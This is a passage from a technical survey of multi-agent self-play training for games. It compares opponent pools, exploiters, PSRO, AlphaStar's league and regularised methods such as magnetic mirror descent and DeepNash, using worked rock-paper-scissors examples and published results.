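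Chance could also explain some of these differences, because each entry comes from one training run. Over 1,000 games, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the 2.9-point gap between current copies and checkpoints with PPO is little more than one standard error of the difference. The 5.7-point gap to Smart-only training is larger than luck in the test games would normally produce, but a second training run with a different random seed might move it in either direction, and Patwa advises caution about small differences. Current copies came out ahead in all six comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the three columns in each row test the same network.

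The training was also short, between 7 and 13 hours on one laptop. Forgetting takes time to become a problem, and Patwa expects that checkpoints might help in longer runs. All three test engines follow simple rules, so playing against them might not reveal that a learner had become predictable. Because Big 2 has four players, Robinson's theorem would not guarantee an equilibrium even with perfect fictitious play. The study is good evidence that old checkpoints and a single engine can be a poor use of a small training budget, but it provides little evidence about large budgets.

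### Language models against fixed opponents

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, made a similar comparison with large language models, but to test whether playing games improves reasoning on other tasks, such as mathematics. They trained models on text versions of tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game called Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and training ran for 400 steps of 128 games each. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%.

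They also replaced the copy with fixed opponents. Against a player that moved at random, training collapsed. Against two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner improved for a while and then levelled off, with smaller gains than self-play gave. To explain the difference, Liu and colleagues compared win rates during training:

| Training step | Fixed-opponent learner vs Gemini | Self-play learner vs itself 16 steps earlier |
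|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They interpret the left column as a learner finding Gemini's weaknesses and the right column as a challenge that keeps pace with the learner. The scores don't establish either point, because a learner that was truly improving would also go from 0% to 62.5% against Gemini, and a score near 50% against a recent copy is compatible with rapid progress, a loop or no learning at all. The better evidence is that the fixed-opponent learners did worse on tests unrelated to their training opponent. Even in that comparison, self-play had the advantage of learning from both players' moves, as it did in Big 2.

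The first column shows a practical problem. The learner won none of its games at step 16, so it had little to learn from. By the end it was winning most of its games, and there was no stronger version of the opponent to switch to.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, later re-ran SPIRAL with its official code as a baseline for their own method, again starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, SPIRAL scored 42.3% against the untrained model's 24.3%, a larger gain than Liu and colleagues had reported. On a test from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, it scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The test has only 40 questions, so the drop amounts to two questions. Liu and colleagues had averaged 32 attempts at each question, so their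 figure is much less noisy. Feng and colleagues also reported that a training run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 200 on faster chips for the original runs.

The re-run therefore gives some support to the claim that playing games can improve reasoning, but also some reason to doubt how general the improvement is. It does not test whether a language model learns less from a fixed opponent than from itself, because Feng and colleagues compared two forms of self-play only with each other and with the untrained model. The main evidence for that claim is still Liu and colleagues' own comparison.

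### An engine that keeps pace with the learner

Many game engines have adjustable strength. A chess engine can search fewer positions or deliberately choose a worse move, and KataGo can use fewer visits. One possible way around the problem in Liu and colleagues' table is to start the engine at a weak setting and strengthen it whenever the learner wins more than, say, 55% of its recent games.

The argument for matching an engine's strength to the learner's is that close games give more information. A game that the learner has an even chance of winning carries one bit of information about how well it played, the most that a win or a loss can carry. A game that it has a 5% chance of winning carries 0.29 bits on average. Playing against current copies keeps the learner's win rate near 50% automatically. An adjustable engine can do the same, but it plays differently from the learner and can punish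 errors that the copies share. In the earlier example of the undefended knight, the copy seldom took the piece, while almost any chess engine would.

Raising an opponent's strength doesn't necessarily make its play more varied. Wang and colleagues raised the strength of their exploiter's opponent in this way, and the exploiter beat KataGo but still ranked as a beginner against people. This was a success for them because they wanted an exploiter. Training a general player against a single engine follows the same procedure and may have the same outcome, since all of an engine's strength settings usually share the same evaluation of positions, and therefore the same blind spots.

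The method of weakening the engine also affects what the learner learns. If the lower settings insert random blunders, they reward the learner for playing safe and waiting for one. If they reduce search, the engine misses deep tactics, which rewards the learner for setting traps that fail against stronger settings. Each increase in strength then undoes part of what the learner has just learned. Once the learner outgrows the top setting, the engine is a weak fixed opponent. AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of chess training, so from then on Stockfish would have been a weaker opponent at the same time per move.

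Patwa's Smart engine and Liu and colleagues' fixed opponents each played at a single strength, so neither experiment shows how an adjustable engine would have done. Answering that would require comparing self-play with training against an adjustable engine, using the same number of training decisions for each, and testing the resulting agents against opponents that neither had faced.

### Choosing the mix

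The most direct evidence of whether a run needs old opponents is a table of results among its own checkpoints. If the newest version beats all the older ones by a wide margin, such as 95% of the time, it learns little from playing them, and giving them a large share of the training games is wasteful. If it loses to a version that it used to beat, as Tang and colleagues' evaders and pursuers did, that version belongs in the training games. Prioritised sampling selects such versions automatically, provided that every checkpoint plays enough games to keep the win rates current.

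Old checkpoints matter more in long runs than in short ones, and more when two separate networks are learning, because one can get too far ahead of the other. They also matter more in games with loops, where beating the latest version is weak evidence that a player can beat the others. For a small training budget in a game where skill mostly adds up, the Big 2 result favours current copies. In most other cases, a sensible starting point is to play mostly against the current copy and less often against past ones. The share given to past versions was 20% in OpenAI Five, 20% to 40% in Rho and colleagues' work, and 50% in Gavin and Bronz's. Nobody has shown that one of these figures is best, and the right one probably depends on the game.

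Fixed engines work best as a supplement to other opponents. Tang and colleagues used a rule-based opponent to teach their first drones to fly and chase, before any learned opponent existed. Singh's Territory Paint Wars learner played a random opponent in a fifth of its games, which was enough to stop it from losing to random play. Training against an engine alone is narrow, because the learner sees the positions that the engine prefers and is rewarded for anything that beats it. An engine used in training also no longer provides a neutral test of the result, so it makes sense to keep a strong one, such as Stockfish in chess, out of the training pool.

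Older checkpoints and fixed engines can expose a learner only to strategies that those opponents already play. Checkpoints preserve strategies discovered earlier in the run, and an engine adds those that came from its programmers or its own training. A pool of every saved KataGo version, for example, would contain thousands of strong Go players, but none that tries to capture a ring-shaped group of stones by surrounding it.

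## Training against opponents built to find weaknesses

Each checkpoint in a training run is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so the pool holds only strategies that the learner could reach through small changes that each helped immediately. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the gaps this leaves. StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight under fog of war. If a policy has learned to fight with ground units, building a few aircraft and using them clumsily makes it lose more often, so training steers it away from aircraft even if skilled use of them would win. Every checkpoint from such a run fights on the ground, and the learner never practises defending against an air attack.

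An exploiter can fill such a gap because it is rewarded only for beating one target, so its strategy can be strange or generally weak. Testers usually train exploiters after the learner has finished training, as they did against KataGo. A trainer can also add exploiters to the opponent pool during the run, so that the learner has to fix each weakness before a new exploiter looks for the next.

### Double oracle

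The idea is older than deep learning. McMahan, Gordon and Blum published an algorithm called *double oracle* in 2003, in which an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a best response. In a game with the same strategies for both players, it works like this:

1. Start with a pool of one or more strategies.
2. Play every strategy in the pool against every other and write the results in a table.
3. Solve the table for an equilibrium, meaning a mixture of the pool's strategies that nothing in the pool beats on average.
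4. Search the whole game, not just the pool, for the best response to that mixture.
5. If the best response wins more than it loses, add it to the pool and go back to step 2. Otherwise the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game.

Some children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose to it, while paper covers the well and wins. With one point for a win, starting from rock, the algorithm runs as follows:

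| Round | Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response in the whole game | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper (tied with well) | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Well | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock, paper, scissors, well | A third each of paper, scissors and well | None | 0 |

In round 3, the well beats rock and scissors and loses to paper, so it averages (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3 of a point against the mixture. This weakness would not appear in a table of results among rock, paper and scissors, because none of them beats the mixture. In round 4, rock drops out of the mixture because the well gets the same results as rock against paper and scissors and also beats rock.

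In a finite game, the process must end because every round adds a strategy not already in the pool. In the worst case it has to add every strategy, as Lanctot and colleagues note of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. They also cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium needs only a small fraction of the available strategies.

### Policy-space response oracles

Nobody can search every strategy in a game like StarCraft. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace each strategy with a neural network and the exact search with reinforcement learning. If the pool holds frozen policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ and the mixture gives them weights $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$, the next policy is

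$$\pi_{K+1}\approx\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k\,J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

where $J$ is the average result over both seats. In practice, the program draws one frozen opponent before each training game according to the weights. When training stops, the new policy joins the pool, and it plays enough games against the others to fill in its row of the table. The finished product is a pool with a set of weights, and before each real game the program draws one policy and uses it throughout.

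The weights need not come from an equilibrium. If they are all equal, PSRO becomes a form of fictitious play, and if the newest policy gets all the weight, each policy trains only against the one before it. With pure equilibrium weights, the next policy in round 2 of the example would train only against paper and get no practice against rock. To avoid this, Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy in the pool a minimum share of the games.

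PSRO also lacks double oracle's guarantee, because reinforcement learning may miss the best response. If the learner in round 3 never discovered the well, training would stop with a mixture that seems unbeatable but loses a third of a point per game to an opponent who plays the well.

The table also takes a lot of computing resources. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players it has $K^n$ entries, so 20 policies per player means 400 entries in a two-player game and 160,000 in a four-player game. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game. To save time, Lanctot and colleagues trained a fixed number of policies in parallel against slightly outdated copies of each other, without storing the full table.

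Zhang and colleagues describe many later versions of PSRO. Pipeline PSRO trains policies in parallel while keeping a guarantee of convergence. Another version chooses among the policies at each decision instead of once per game. Work on making PSRO more efficient continues in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), which aims to remove the simulated games, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026). *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the policies.

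### Which games need a pool

Plain self-play works on the transitive part of a game but can go round in circles on the cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with the *disc game*, in which each policy is a point on a disc and policy $v$ scores $v_1w_2-v_2w_1$ against policy $w$. The centre ties with every other point, and three points evenly spaced around it form rock-paper-scissors. If a learner at (1, 0) plays a copy of itself, moving to (1, −0.1) earns it 0.1 points against the copy. Every further step of this kind moves it round the disc and slightly away from the centre, the only policy that no opponent can beat.

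Most games combine both parts. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) compares the combination to an upright spinning top. Height stands for strength, and width for how many policies of similar strength beat each other in loops. The top is narrow at both ends and widest in the middle.

The upper end is narrow because policies with zero exploitability tie with each other on average, so they can't form a loop. The same argument with wins and losses swapped explains why the lower end, where the worst policies are, is also narrow. In between, players can have different weaknesses. One middling chess player may attack well but misplay endgames, another may defend well but know few openings, and a third may lose to one and beat the other.

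Researchers can measure the width by finding an equilibrium among a sample of players, removing the players in it as the top layer, and repeating the process on the rest to find each lower layer. A large layer contains many players who beat each other in loops. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) applied this method to human games and found the widest layers between 1300 and 1700 Elo, in every year and on every online platform it examined.

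Czarnecki and colleagues then varied the size of the training pool. In most of their games, training kept cycling unless the pool was above a threshold size, where it covered enough of the loops for training to reach the strongest policy. Plain self-play was enough in a fully transitive game, while no pool was large enough to stop the cycling in the disc game. This suggests that a pool matters most in the middle of a run, when the learner is competent but still has large weaknesses.

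But this picture depends on which strategies the researchers sampled. A sample of ordinary strong Go players would have missed the loop among KataGo, amateurs and the ring attack, because that loop involves a superhuman player.

A pool of policies can also grow without becoming more varied. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several training rules on Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas and the player with more coins in an area wins it. Plain self-play did worst when judged by its final policy alone. When all the policies from the run counted as a pool, self-play slightly outperformed both training against the equilibrium mixture and training against all past policies equally, so much of the benefit in this game came from keeping a pool at all. A fourth rule, which trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against the ones that it beats or ties,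 did better than the others. It builds on each policy's strengths and so keeps the pool varied, whereas training rock to beat paper would make it more like scissors.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind published in 2019, applied these ideas to StarCraft II on a very large scale. Its opponent pool was a *league*, in which different learners had different jobs. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units, so the league had a set of four learners for each race:

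| Role | Learners per race | Opponents | After saving a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 1 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% players it has forgotten how to beat and past main exploiters | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 1 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions if it is losing badly | Always restarts |
| League exploiter | 2 | All past players in the league | Restarts a quarter of the time |

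The league's purpose was to train the main agents. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter normally saved a copy of itself once it had won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or when it reached a time limit. Past players were chosen as opponents by prioritised sampling. A restarted exploiter went back to a policy that Vinyals and colleagues had trained to imitate human play from 971,000 games.

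AlphaStar reached the top human league on the official online servers with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The final version won 61 of its 90 games. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these results don't measure how it would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and study it.

They also trained smaller leagues on one map with one race, to see what each role added:

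| League | Elo of the main agent | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Plus main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Plus league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

By the Elo formula, the main agent from the full league would score about 84% against the one trained without exploiters. The last column compares the leagues when each can use its best mixture of players, and shows a larger gain. Results in both columns are better with exploiters, but each exploiter is an additional learner, so the larger leagues may also have used more computing power. In another test, a main agent that played only against its current version reached 1519 Elo, but its win rate against the past player it did worst against averaged 46%. Playing half its games against past players raised this to 71%, with a similar Elo.

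Human games made a bigger difference than exploiters did. The Elo was 1540 with human games and 149 without them, on a scale where a program that never acts has an Elo of zero. Exploiters that restart from a policy trained on human games begin with a wide range of human strategies, including air attacks, so these results don't show that exploiters could have found so much variety by themselves.

The league ran 12 learners for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips, for a total of about 17,000 chip-days. It saved nearly 900 players. Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, so about three-quarters of the chips were used to train opponents.

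### What later systems changed

In AlphaStar's league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller StarCraft II project, considered it inefficient, because an exploiter that rarely catches up with the main agent seldom shows it anything new. Both readings could be right. An exploiter's failure is weak evidence of robustness if a restart has left it weeks of training behind the main agent.

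TStarBot-X kept the exploiters but trained them continually, and they stayed competitive with the main agent. Its league had one main agent and eight exploiters, and 452 of the 583 players it saved in 57 days were exploiters. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) reports that the run used 144 graphics processors, compared with about 3,000 for AlphaStar. The paper describes the results as comparable, although TStarBot-X's network was about a seventh the size of AlphaStar's.

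*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) dropped the league exploiters. Its league has one main agent that trains continuously and one exploiter that restarts every generation and plays only the newest main agent. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* kept all the roles but gave each exploiter a specific goal, and also trained the players to model what their opponent was doing. It reports that exploiters with goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

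Bairamian and colleagues trained an exploiter using the target's own evaluation of the game. Besides the usual reward for winning, the exploiter gets a small reward whenever the target's critic rates the target's position as bad. It learned faster than a standard exploiter in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the Atari game Boxing.

The approach works less well when the target's evaluation is wrong, which is often the weakness an exploiter needs to find. In the ring attack, KataGo rated its position as winning until shortly before it lost, so this extra reward would have discouraged the attack. The researchers kept the weight on the extra reward low, between 0.005 and 0.1. In Connect Four, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, an exploiter that relied entirely on the opponent's evaluation failed to learn and lost most of its games.

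### Winning more from weak opponents

The choice of opponent pool can change what the learner is trying to do as well as how robust it is. In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO with equilibrium weights would settle on playing each move a third of the time, which only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. A player who recognised the habit would win every round by playing paper.

Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to recognise such habits. It played the miniature games Kuhn poker and Leduc poker against its highest-rated past versions, other past versions from a separate store, and deliberately flawed players written by hand, such as one that almost always raises and another that almost always folds. The program also reads a record of all earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can adjust during a session.

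The table shows average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. Familiar opponents are the flawed players that the program trained against, and new opponents are flawed players that it had not encountered before. The last column shows the most that a player with full knowledge of an opponent's policy could win from it, averaged over the opponents.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem, record hidden | AlphaExploitem | Maximum |
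|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium policy, and its winnings fell by about half when it had no access to earlier hands. A version trained only against its own best past versions won about 0.5 from the familiar players. The new opponents were mostly variations on the same styles, such as a slightly less aggressive player who raises a lot, so they are a modest test of whether the skill carries over.

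AlphaExploitem lost slightly to an equilibrium policy in Leduc poker, as did the version trained without flawed players. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that learning to exploit weak players did not worsen its play against strong ones, but they did not report AlphaExploitem's exploitability, which is easy to calculate in games this small. Playing an equilibrium opponent is an easy test, as Timbers and colleagues' experiment with Leduc showed.

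Adapting to an opponent also carries a risk, since the opponent can fake a habit and then switch. Suppose the opponent seems to play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always answering with paper earns an average of 0.25 points a round, but loses a full point a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors. If $q$ is the probability that the opponent has switched, paper is worth playing only when $0.25(1-q)>q$, so $q$ has to be below 20%. A cautious player can answer with paper in only a tenth of the rounds and play the equilibrium in the rest. This cuts the expected gain to 0.025 points a round and the worst expected loss to 0.1, without changing their ratio.

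Most of AlphaExploitem's test opponents never changed their play. One opponent, in Kuhn poker, switched between two styles every 50 hands, but it wasn't trying to mislead the program. The results are therefore good evidence of how the program performs against opponents with stable habits, such as casual players, but much weaker evidence of how it performs against an expert who knows how it adapts.

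### When the extra opponents are worth the cost

AlphaExploitem's flawed players take almost no computing power to run because they are short tables of probabilities. Each Leduc run took 12 hours on one graphics processor. Murgoci and colleagues expect such players to be harder to write for full-size poker. No expert has to design a trained exploiter, but each one requires its own training run. In the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, the attacks took about 95% of the computing power.

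A pool full of exploiters also makes ratings harder to interpret. More than three-quarters of the players saved by TStarBot-X were exploiters, so a main agent's average win rate against that league would mostly measure its results against them, and it might have learned to beat many of them long ago. Weighting opponents by their share of the pool's equilibrium mixture avoids part of this problem. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of scissors to a pool changes average win rates but not the mixtures of results the pool can achieve.

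Equilibrium weights depend on an accurate table, and too few games per pairing can reverse the order of two similar policies. The weights also don't account for strategies missing from the pool. AlphaStar's league equilibrium gave little weight to old players, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that training was not cycling. That is reasonable evidence about the players in the league, but rock, paper and scissors also looked balanced in round 3 of the example until the well was added.

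A trainer can check with fairly little compute whether exploiters are likely to help by testing a checkpoint against a few of them partway through the run. If one of them wins well over half its games, it belongs in the pool. If they all lose, a full league may waste compute, unless the exploiters had too little training. In games small enough for an exact test, Rudolph and colleagues found that a single learner with a penalty for predictable play could do as well as PSRO without a pool.

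## Stabilising self-play without other opponents

Checkpoints, engines and exploiters stabilise training by changing the learner's opponents. The learner can instead keep playing its current copy, with an update that penalises the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, such as one that chooses every action with equal probability. This penalty is called *regularisation*. It needs no opponent pool or table of results, and requires training only one network.

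### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *magnetic mirror descent* (MMD). At each decision, the new policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q_t(a)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the average result of action $a$ against the current copy, $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\rho$ is the reference, which Sokota and colleagues call the magnet. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ measures how far one policy is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The terms do different jobs:

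- The value term favours actions that do well against the copy, as any policy gradient does.
- The pull, with strength $\alpha$, holds the policy near the reference.
- The step limit keeps the new policy close to the current one. A larger step size $\eta$ allows a bigger change.

When the reference is uniform, the pull towards it amounts to a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. PPO has long had a setting for this bonus, so a learner may need little more than a higher value.

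For a short list of actions, the maximum has an exact formula:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. With $\alpha=0$, this is the multiplicative weights update that spiralled outwards in rock-paper-scissors.

This example uses the same starting policy of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, with step size 1, pull strength 0.5 and a uniform reference. Multiplying by the exponentials gives 0.5, 0.321 and 0.195, as before. The uniform reference multiplies all three numbers by the same factor, so it cancels in the rescaling. Raising the three numbers to the power $1/1.5 = 2/3$ gives 0.630, 0.469 and 0.336, and dividing by their sum gives about 44% rock, 33% paper and 23% scissors. Exploitability falls from 0.25 to about 0.21, whereas the update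 without the pull raised it to 0.30.

The two-thirds power helps because it narrows the gaps between the numbers. Repeated updates still circle through the three moves, but they spiral inwards. After 14 updates exploitability is below 0.01, compared with 0.80 without the pull. Close to the equilibrium, an unregularised step of size 1 multiplies the distance from it by about 1.15. The pull divides that factor by $1+\alpha\eta=1.5$, so each regularised step multiplies the distance by about 0.77. Stopping the outward spiral takes a pull of at least about 0.15 at this step size, but only about 0.02 at a step size of 0.1.

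Sokota and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $L$ is the largest payoff in the game's table and the step size is at most $\alpha/L^2$, a measure of distance to a fixed target policy shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\alpha\eta$ with every update. The example converges even though its step size is twice what the theorem allows. The theorem applies to the latest policy, while the one for fictitious play covers only the average of all past policies. The proof treats a player's strategy for the whole game as one object, but a neural network applies the rule separately in each information set. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), recent work has extended such guarantees to that case.

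### Removing the bias

A pull towards uniform play does no harm in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where uniform play is the equilibrium, but it distorts the result in most games. If rock's win over scissors is worth two points, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. A learner with a uniform reference and a pull of strength 0.5 settles at about 34%, 44% and 22%, and an opponent who always plays paper then wins 0.12 points a round. Longer training doesn't help, because the update converges to this policy. Game theorists call it a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best.

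One remedy is to weaken the pull. At a strength of 0.05, the learner settles near 26%, 50% and 24%, with an exploitability of about 0.02. But the theorem's maximum step size is then a tenth as large, and a step of any given size closes a tenth as much of the distance, so guaranteed progress is about a hundred times slower. Researchers therefore usually start with a strong pull and reduce it during training, which they call *annealing*.

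The other remedy keeps the strength fixed and moves the reference. Once the learner settles, its policy becomes the new reference, and training continues from there. In the weighted game with a strength of 0.5, this gives:

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 34% | 44% | 22% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 28% | 52% | 20% | 0.07 |
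| 3 | 24% | 53% | 23% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 24% | 50% | 26% | 0.02 |

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *NashPG* that repeated rounds of this kind bring the policy strictly closer to equilibrium until the policy reaches it. The proof measures closeness by a distance such as KL, not by exploitability. In the example, the KL distance falls to about a third of its previous value each round, while exploitability falls less evenly.

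Sokota and colleagues tested both remedies in small games with exact payoffs. Both did about as well as or better than *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard way to solve poker-like games small enough to store in a table, but an improved version of CFR did best.

### Regularised Nash dynamics and DeepNash

Researchers used a pull to stop cycling before MMD. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) showed that a standard learning rule keeps returning near its earlier policies in games with hidden information. It also showed that changing the rewards makes the rule converge to a slightly different equilibrium, from which the original can be recovered.

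Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) built DeepMind's program DeepNash on this method, *regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Each side has about $10^{66}$ possible arrangements, too many for the search methods of the time, so DeepNash chooses moves directly from its network without estimating what the hidden pieces are.

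R-NaD puts the pull into the reward. If a player chooses action $a$ and the opponent chooses $b$, the player's reward becomes

$$r-\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}+\alpha\ln\frac{\pi'(b)}{\rho'(b)}$$

where the primes mark the opponent's policy and reference. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. The learner trains on this altered game until its policy settles, makes that policy the next reference, and repeats.

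Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players' reference strategies start at 99.9% heads, and the strength of the pull towards them is 0.2. In the first round, one player settles at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%. Further rounds move both towards the equilibrium of 50%. A stronger pull makes each round settle faster but leaves the players closer to their references, so more rounds may be necessary.

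Another problem is that a neural network's usual output layer gives every action some probability, however bad. Even rare blunders matter in a game of several hundred moves, so the team trained DeepNash further with its least likely actions removed, and filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs, none of which it had met in training. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site, and won 42. That put it third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also bluffed. In one game it chased a strong piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its highest piece, and the opponent lost a spy trying to capture the scout.

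These results made DeepNash the first program to play Stratego at human expert level. Its 84% win rate comes from fifty games, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Its exploitability is unknown because nobody can calculate a best response in a game this large. A later program, Ataraxos, has since replaced it as the strongest approach to Stratego, reaching superhuman strength with a uniform reference and a pull that weakened during training.

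### Seven methods over 7,000 runs

DeepNash made it seem that stable self-play needed a specialised method. Rudolph and colleagues tested the opposite idea in a 2025 comparison accepted at ICLR 2026. They noticed that PPO already has counterparts to all of MMD's terms, since it raises expected results, includes an entropy bonus and limits the size of each update. They reasoned that if MMD works, a well-tuned PPO should too, and neither should do worse than methods built on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

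They used the five games in their exp-a-spiel package, Liar's Dice and four hidden-move versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe. Hex and tic-tac-toe each have two sets of rules, which differ when a player tries to take a cell that the opponent secretly holds. In the classical version the player tries another cell, and in the *abrupt* version the player loses the turn. All results below use exact exploitability unless stated otherwise:

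| Method | Main idea | Exploitability compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus | In the strongest group |
| PPG | PPO with an extra training phase | In the strongest group |
| MMD | PPO with an added KL limit on step size | In the strongest group |
| R-NaD | Reference that moves in rounds | Sometimes level with that group, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play with neural networks | Sometimes level with that group, usually worse |
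| PSRO | Growing pool with equilibrium weights | Mostly poor, with occasional success in classical Hex |
| ESCHER | CFR with neural networks | Poor in every game |

For each method in each game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best combinations with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. The best of 50 combinations may have scored well partly by luck, and new seeds remove that advantage. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the project used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

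The results were similar when the policies played each other. PPO, PPG and MMD matched or beat the rest and were roughly level with one another.

The structure of Hex explains some of PSRO's occasional success. Under the classical rules, the first player can always win without randomising, even though the opponent's moves are hidden. PSRO adds nearly deterministic policies, which suit a game with a single winning plan better than one that requires precise mixing.

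The strength of the entropy bonus mattered more than any other setting for PPO, PPG and MMD. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Those defaults reflect problems with a single learner, where too much randomness mostly wastes time. A researcher who ran PPO with them would therefore have seen it fail, and could easily have concluded that it doesn't work in games with hidden information.

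Even methods in the strongest group can play well short of equilibrium. Using trained exploiters, Rudolph and colleagues measured the exploitability of their MMD code at about 0.14 in classical hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Hex. A version of CFR that stored the full game in tables reached 0.0004 and 0.001. The five games are useful for comparing neural methods because exact answers are available, but a tabular method is the better choice for simply solving them.

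Yu and colleagues suspected that R-NaD's weak results came from its learning rule, which has had less development than PPO. Their method, NashPG, combines a reference that moves in rounds with PPO-style updates. Its exploitability was as low as or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc poker, hidden Hex and hidden tic-tac-toe, and it did as well or better in matches of Battleship and no-limit poker. A method with a moving reference can therefore perform well, and R-NaD's weak results may be little evidence against that part of its design.

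### What a defender of opponent pools could reply

The obvious objection is that the games are small. Four of the five use nine-cell boards, and training takes minutes or hours. AlphaStar's exploiters were useful because they introduced strategies that the main agent would probably not have discovered. An entropy bonus makes a learner vary its next action, but varying one action at a time seldom produces a long, coordinated plan.

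*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) provides some evidence on this from a simple fighting game in which players move, block and attack in real time. One special attack requires a player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive decisions and then release it while pressing a direction. A random player does this about 0.001% of the time, and learners almost never used the attack. One version of PPO learned it briefly and then lost it, and McDonald and colleagues suggest that a stronger entropy bonus could make such moves even harder to keep. Their learner with a pool of old checkpoints didn't discover the attack, so a pool doesn't solve the problem unless one of its checkpoints already uses the move.

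In direct matches, a learner that played against a pool of old checkpoints, chosen by prioritised sampling, had a positive average result against every other method, including two versions of PPO with entropy bonuses. But when the researchers trained exploiters against the finished policies, they found no statistically significant difference between the pool learner and either PPO version. They ran each method five times with only light tuning, and they make no firm claim about which is best.

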